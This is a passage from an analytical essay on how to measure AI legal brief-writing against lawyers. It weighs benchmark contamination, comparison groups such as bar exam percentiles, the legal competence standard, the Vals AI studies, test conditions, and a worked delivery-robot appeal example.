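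Testers can also invent the case, as Harvey did with the Crestview acquisition, so that no model can have read a brief from it. But someone who invents a case usually has certain arguments in mind, and may leave out the irrelevant and awkward facts that fill a real record. *PLawBench* tries to avoid this by adapting real cases to include vague questions, emotional narratives and gaps in the facts. Its aim is realism, but changing the facts should also make a memorised outcome less useful. A tester could also change a fact that ought to reverse the argument, and if the brief stays the same, the model is probably relying on memory.

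Testers can also keep their questions private, to varying degrees. *Legal Research Bench* has 413 questions. Vals AI publishes five, licenses 200 to interested parties and uses the other 208 only for its own leaderboard. If a model did much better on the licensed questions than on the secret ones, that would suggest the licensed ones had leaked. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% on the secret questions, and OpenAI reported that it scored 38.7% on 200 private questions, presumably the licensed ones, so there is no sign of a leak in that case. However, outsiders can't check whether secret questions and rubrics are any good.

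### A supplied file or open research

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark limits agents to the materials supplied with each task. In *Legal Research Bench*, agents can search the web and a database of court opinions, and they have up to three hours for each question. A Thomson Reuters litigation task falls between the two, since the agent receives only an antitrust complaint but has to research possible defences.

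Claude Opus 5 passed 11.7% of Harvey's private tasks and 55.3% of the questions in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, but open research may be slightly harder per criterion. A response passes only if it meets every criterion, and Harvey's rubrics average about 60 criteria while Vals AI's average 9.35. Opus 5 met 94.1% of Harvey's criteria. If it met the same share of Vals AI's, each independently, it would pass about 57% of the questions (0.941^9.35), close to its actual score. Errors tend to cluster, which raises the pass rate for a given share of criteria met, so Opus 5 probably met somewhat less than 94% of Vals AI's criteria.

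Open research also makes contamination harder to prevent, because an agent with a search engine may find the answer online. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* criticises BrowseComp, a test of web search, for rewarding memorised knowledge and leaked answers more than searching. An agent writing a brief for a real appeal might find the one the human lawyers filed. Restricting the agent to a supplied file prevents this, but then it doesn't have to find the law. An invented dispute under real law, with open research, largely avoids both problems, because the agent can look up the Texas statute on delivery robots but there is no filed brief to find.

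### One bar exam score and four percentiles

The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the choice of case. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the exam, the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 90th percentile matched figures from the exam that Illinois holds in February. Most people who take it then have already failed in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with three other groups:

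| Compared with | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figures for the last two groups are estimates that assume normally distributed scores. For people who passed, Martínez also gives an overall figure of about the 48th percentile. He questions the essay score itself because of problems with how the essays were graded.

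GPT-4 therefore ranked either near the top or slightly below the middle, depending on which test-takers it was compared with. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez thinks people who passed are the right comparison group if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. That seems right, although many of them had yet to practise, so even this group is a poor stand-in for experienced lawyers.

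GPT-4 did much worse on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions, and the essays are closer to brief-writing. Its 15th-percentile score still means it wrote better essays than about one in seven people who qualified. Current models are far better than GPT-4, so the dispute now matters mainly as a reason to be careful with percentiles.

### Associates, specialists and people with no lawyer

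Suppose 100 appeals lawyers each write a brief in the same case, and perfect graders rank an AI's brief above 70 of theirs. The same AI brief would beat a randomly chosen lawyer's brief 70% of the time, always beat the median lawyer's, and always lose to any of the top ten.

The right comparison depends on its purpose. A law firm that wants to use AI for first drafts should compare it with the firm's junior associates, as Kercher did when he praised Claude's writing. A company with a case in the Supreme Court should compare it with the kind of leading advocate the company would hire. For a forecast about matching "a skilled professional", the most natural choice is the median lawyer among those who regularly write appeal briefs. The median of all lawyers would be too low a standard, since many never write one.

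For many people, the alternative to AI is no lawyer at all. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* cites a 2022 study in which low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. An AI that is much worse than the median lawyer could still help them a great deal, provided its mistakes don't leave them worse off.

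### What the law requires of a lawyer

The legal profession's own minimum standard is lower than most forecasters imagine. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to be competent, with the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the work. The official comments add that a general practitioner's skill is often enough, and that a lawyer can take on an unfamiliar field by studying it.

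When a client sues for malpractice, courts ask whether the lawyer used the skill and care that lawyers ordinarily use in similar circumstances, much as patent law measures an idea against an ordinary practitioner's skill. Losing the case or writing a dull brief doesn't prove negligence. The client usually also has to prove that the lawyer's negligence caused a loss.

Courts generally don't hold a lawyer liable for an honest misjudgment on a point of law that reasonable lawyers could dispute, as long as the lawyer researched it. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a divorce lawyer who had not properly researched whether his client had a claim to her husband's retirement benefits. The law was arguably unclear, but the court expected him to find the rules available through standard research and make an informed choice.

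An AI could therefore meet the standard of competence long before its average work matched the median appeals lawyer's. But the standard applies to each client separately, so an AI that neglected one brief would fail to meet it for that client, even if its average was high.

A tester who wants a fixed minimum has to turn "reasonable" into a number. According to EconoTimes, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested AI as a first source of help with civil legal problems and set the threshold for dependable help at 80% of the rubric's criteria. The best of 23 models met 76.4%, but EconoTimes doesn't mention a score for legal-aid lawyers. Without such a score, we can't tell whether 80% is a minimum that nearly every lawyer meets or an ideal that few do.

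### The lawyers in the Vals studies

Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, is unusually open about the lawyers it compared with AI. Several large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Cognia Law, a legal services company, then found "average" independent lawyers with the appropriate skills.

These lawyers got the same instructions and documents as the AI tools and had two weeks to answer. Some of the documents were 100 to 900 pages long. The lawyers worked without generative AI and thought they were doing an ordinary assignment for a client, not taking part in a study. An automated grader marked the answers against lists of required points.

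| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting information | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Redlining contracts | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

The lawyers didn't know about the study, which made their effort realistic but may have lowered their scores. They didn't know that a grader would check their answers point by point, and they tended to write briefly. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly said yes but, unlike every AI tool, didn't mention that the other side sometimes had a period to fix the problem. They deserved to lose marks for this because a client would want to know it. But a lawyer who knew how the client planned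 to use the answer might well have included it.

The AI companies also had an advantage, because they chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from every task, and Harvey withdrew from the research on company filings. Only one AI tool was left in that task, and the lawyers beat it. The lawyers could use Google and the regulator's search page, while the AI tool may not have had access to every type of filing.

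For its 2025 study of legal research, Vals AI used different lawyers, from an American firm, who had experience doing research for clients. They again had two weeks and could use anything except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer blind. The lawyers in the study averaged 69%, lower than every AI product, but they did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI suggests that they had an advantage where the work needed context, judgment or a comparison of several jurisdictions.

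The nearest successor is *Legal Research Bench*, which Vals AI updated on 5 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.8%, but the benchmark has no scores for lawyers. The lawyers' 69% from 2025 isn't comparable, because they answered different questions and got credit for partly correct answers. Vals AI's latest direct comparison with lawyers therefore uses AI answers collected in July 2025, and today's models are much stronger.

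### Time, money, attempts and help

Headlines such as Toohey's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (2026) don't mention working conditions. The professors might have won with two weeks and a library instead of three minutes per answer. But giving both sides equal time isn't obviously fairer. In *Legal Research Bench*, Muse Spark 1.3 Max takes about five minutes per question, so it could make 34 attempts in the three hours allowed.

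Equal spending has its own problems, because AI prices vary widely. Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 55.3%, but Muse Spark cost $0.59 per question and Fable cost $23.06. Both are cheap compared with a lawyer's time. A tester could instead match normal working conditions by giving the lawyer 40 days and a salary, and the AI as much computing as a client would pay for.

The number of attempts can change the result even more. Guha and colleagues point out that a tester who runs a system several times has to decide whether to count the best, worst or average output. A model with a 55% chance of passing each attempt will pass at least one of three independent attempts 91% of the time, but all three only 17% of the time.

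Both Vals studies barred the lawyers from using generative AI. That made sense in 2025 but is becoming less realistic, since most lawyers in the Bloomberg Law survey already used AI for legal research. If the ordinary professional is now a lawyer with an AI, that professional is much harder to match, because the lawyer can submit the AI's draft unchanged whenever it is good enough. An AI working alone would match such lawyers only if their changes did not improve the drafts on average.

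The specification must also include how much help people can give. This could range from ten minutes of a partner's time to the ten person-weeks per task that the Marcus–Brundage bet allows.

### The robot brief under three specifications

Suppose an AI writes the company's brief in the delivery-robot appeal. The draft is clear and well organised. It argues from the purpose of the park rule, from fair warning and from the absurdity of banning wheelchairs. All 30 authorities it cites exist, but it wrongly cites the Texas provision as proof that delivery robots are not vehicles under any Texas law. Three testers receive this draft under different specifications.

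| | Associate's draft | Brief ready to file | Leading advocate's brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | First impression, with the record and all relevant law in a supplied file | Open research, in a state whose highest court has ruled that a motorised wheelbarrow is a vehicle | Open research, on a question no court anywhere has decided |
| Comparison | The median brief from 20 second-year associates | The standard of reasonable competence | A brief by a leading appeals specialist |
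| Time and attempts | One week for the associates, one attempt for the AI | Up to 40 days, one brief submitted | 40 days for the specialist, and the AI may choose among its own drafts |
| Human help | A partner spends 30 minutes correcting each brief | None | None for the AI, and the usual colleagues for the specialist |
| To pass | Most of nine appeals lawyers, reading blind, like it at least as much | Three appeals lawyers find no serious error that a careful lawyer would have avoided | Most of nine retired judges, reading blind, like it at least as much |
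| Likely result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The brief does well when judged as an associate's draft. The partner reads the Texas provision, sees that it applies only "for the purposes of this title" and corrects the sentence in ten minutes. The associates also made mistakes, and the nine lawyers prefer the AI's organisation.

The same text fails as a brief ready to file, even though a merely competent lawyer might have written something duller. It omits the wheelbarrow ruling, which standard research would have turned up and the city will certainly cite. Nobody corrects the Texas error either.

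The test against the leading advocate includes no ruling on wheelbarrows, so they don't matter there. The AI's brief loses because only the specialist found the argument that nobody "brings" a self-driving robot into the park. The AI's draft would probably be fit to file with a corrected Texas citation and two paragraphs on wheelbarrows, but the retired judges could still prefer the specialist's.
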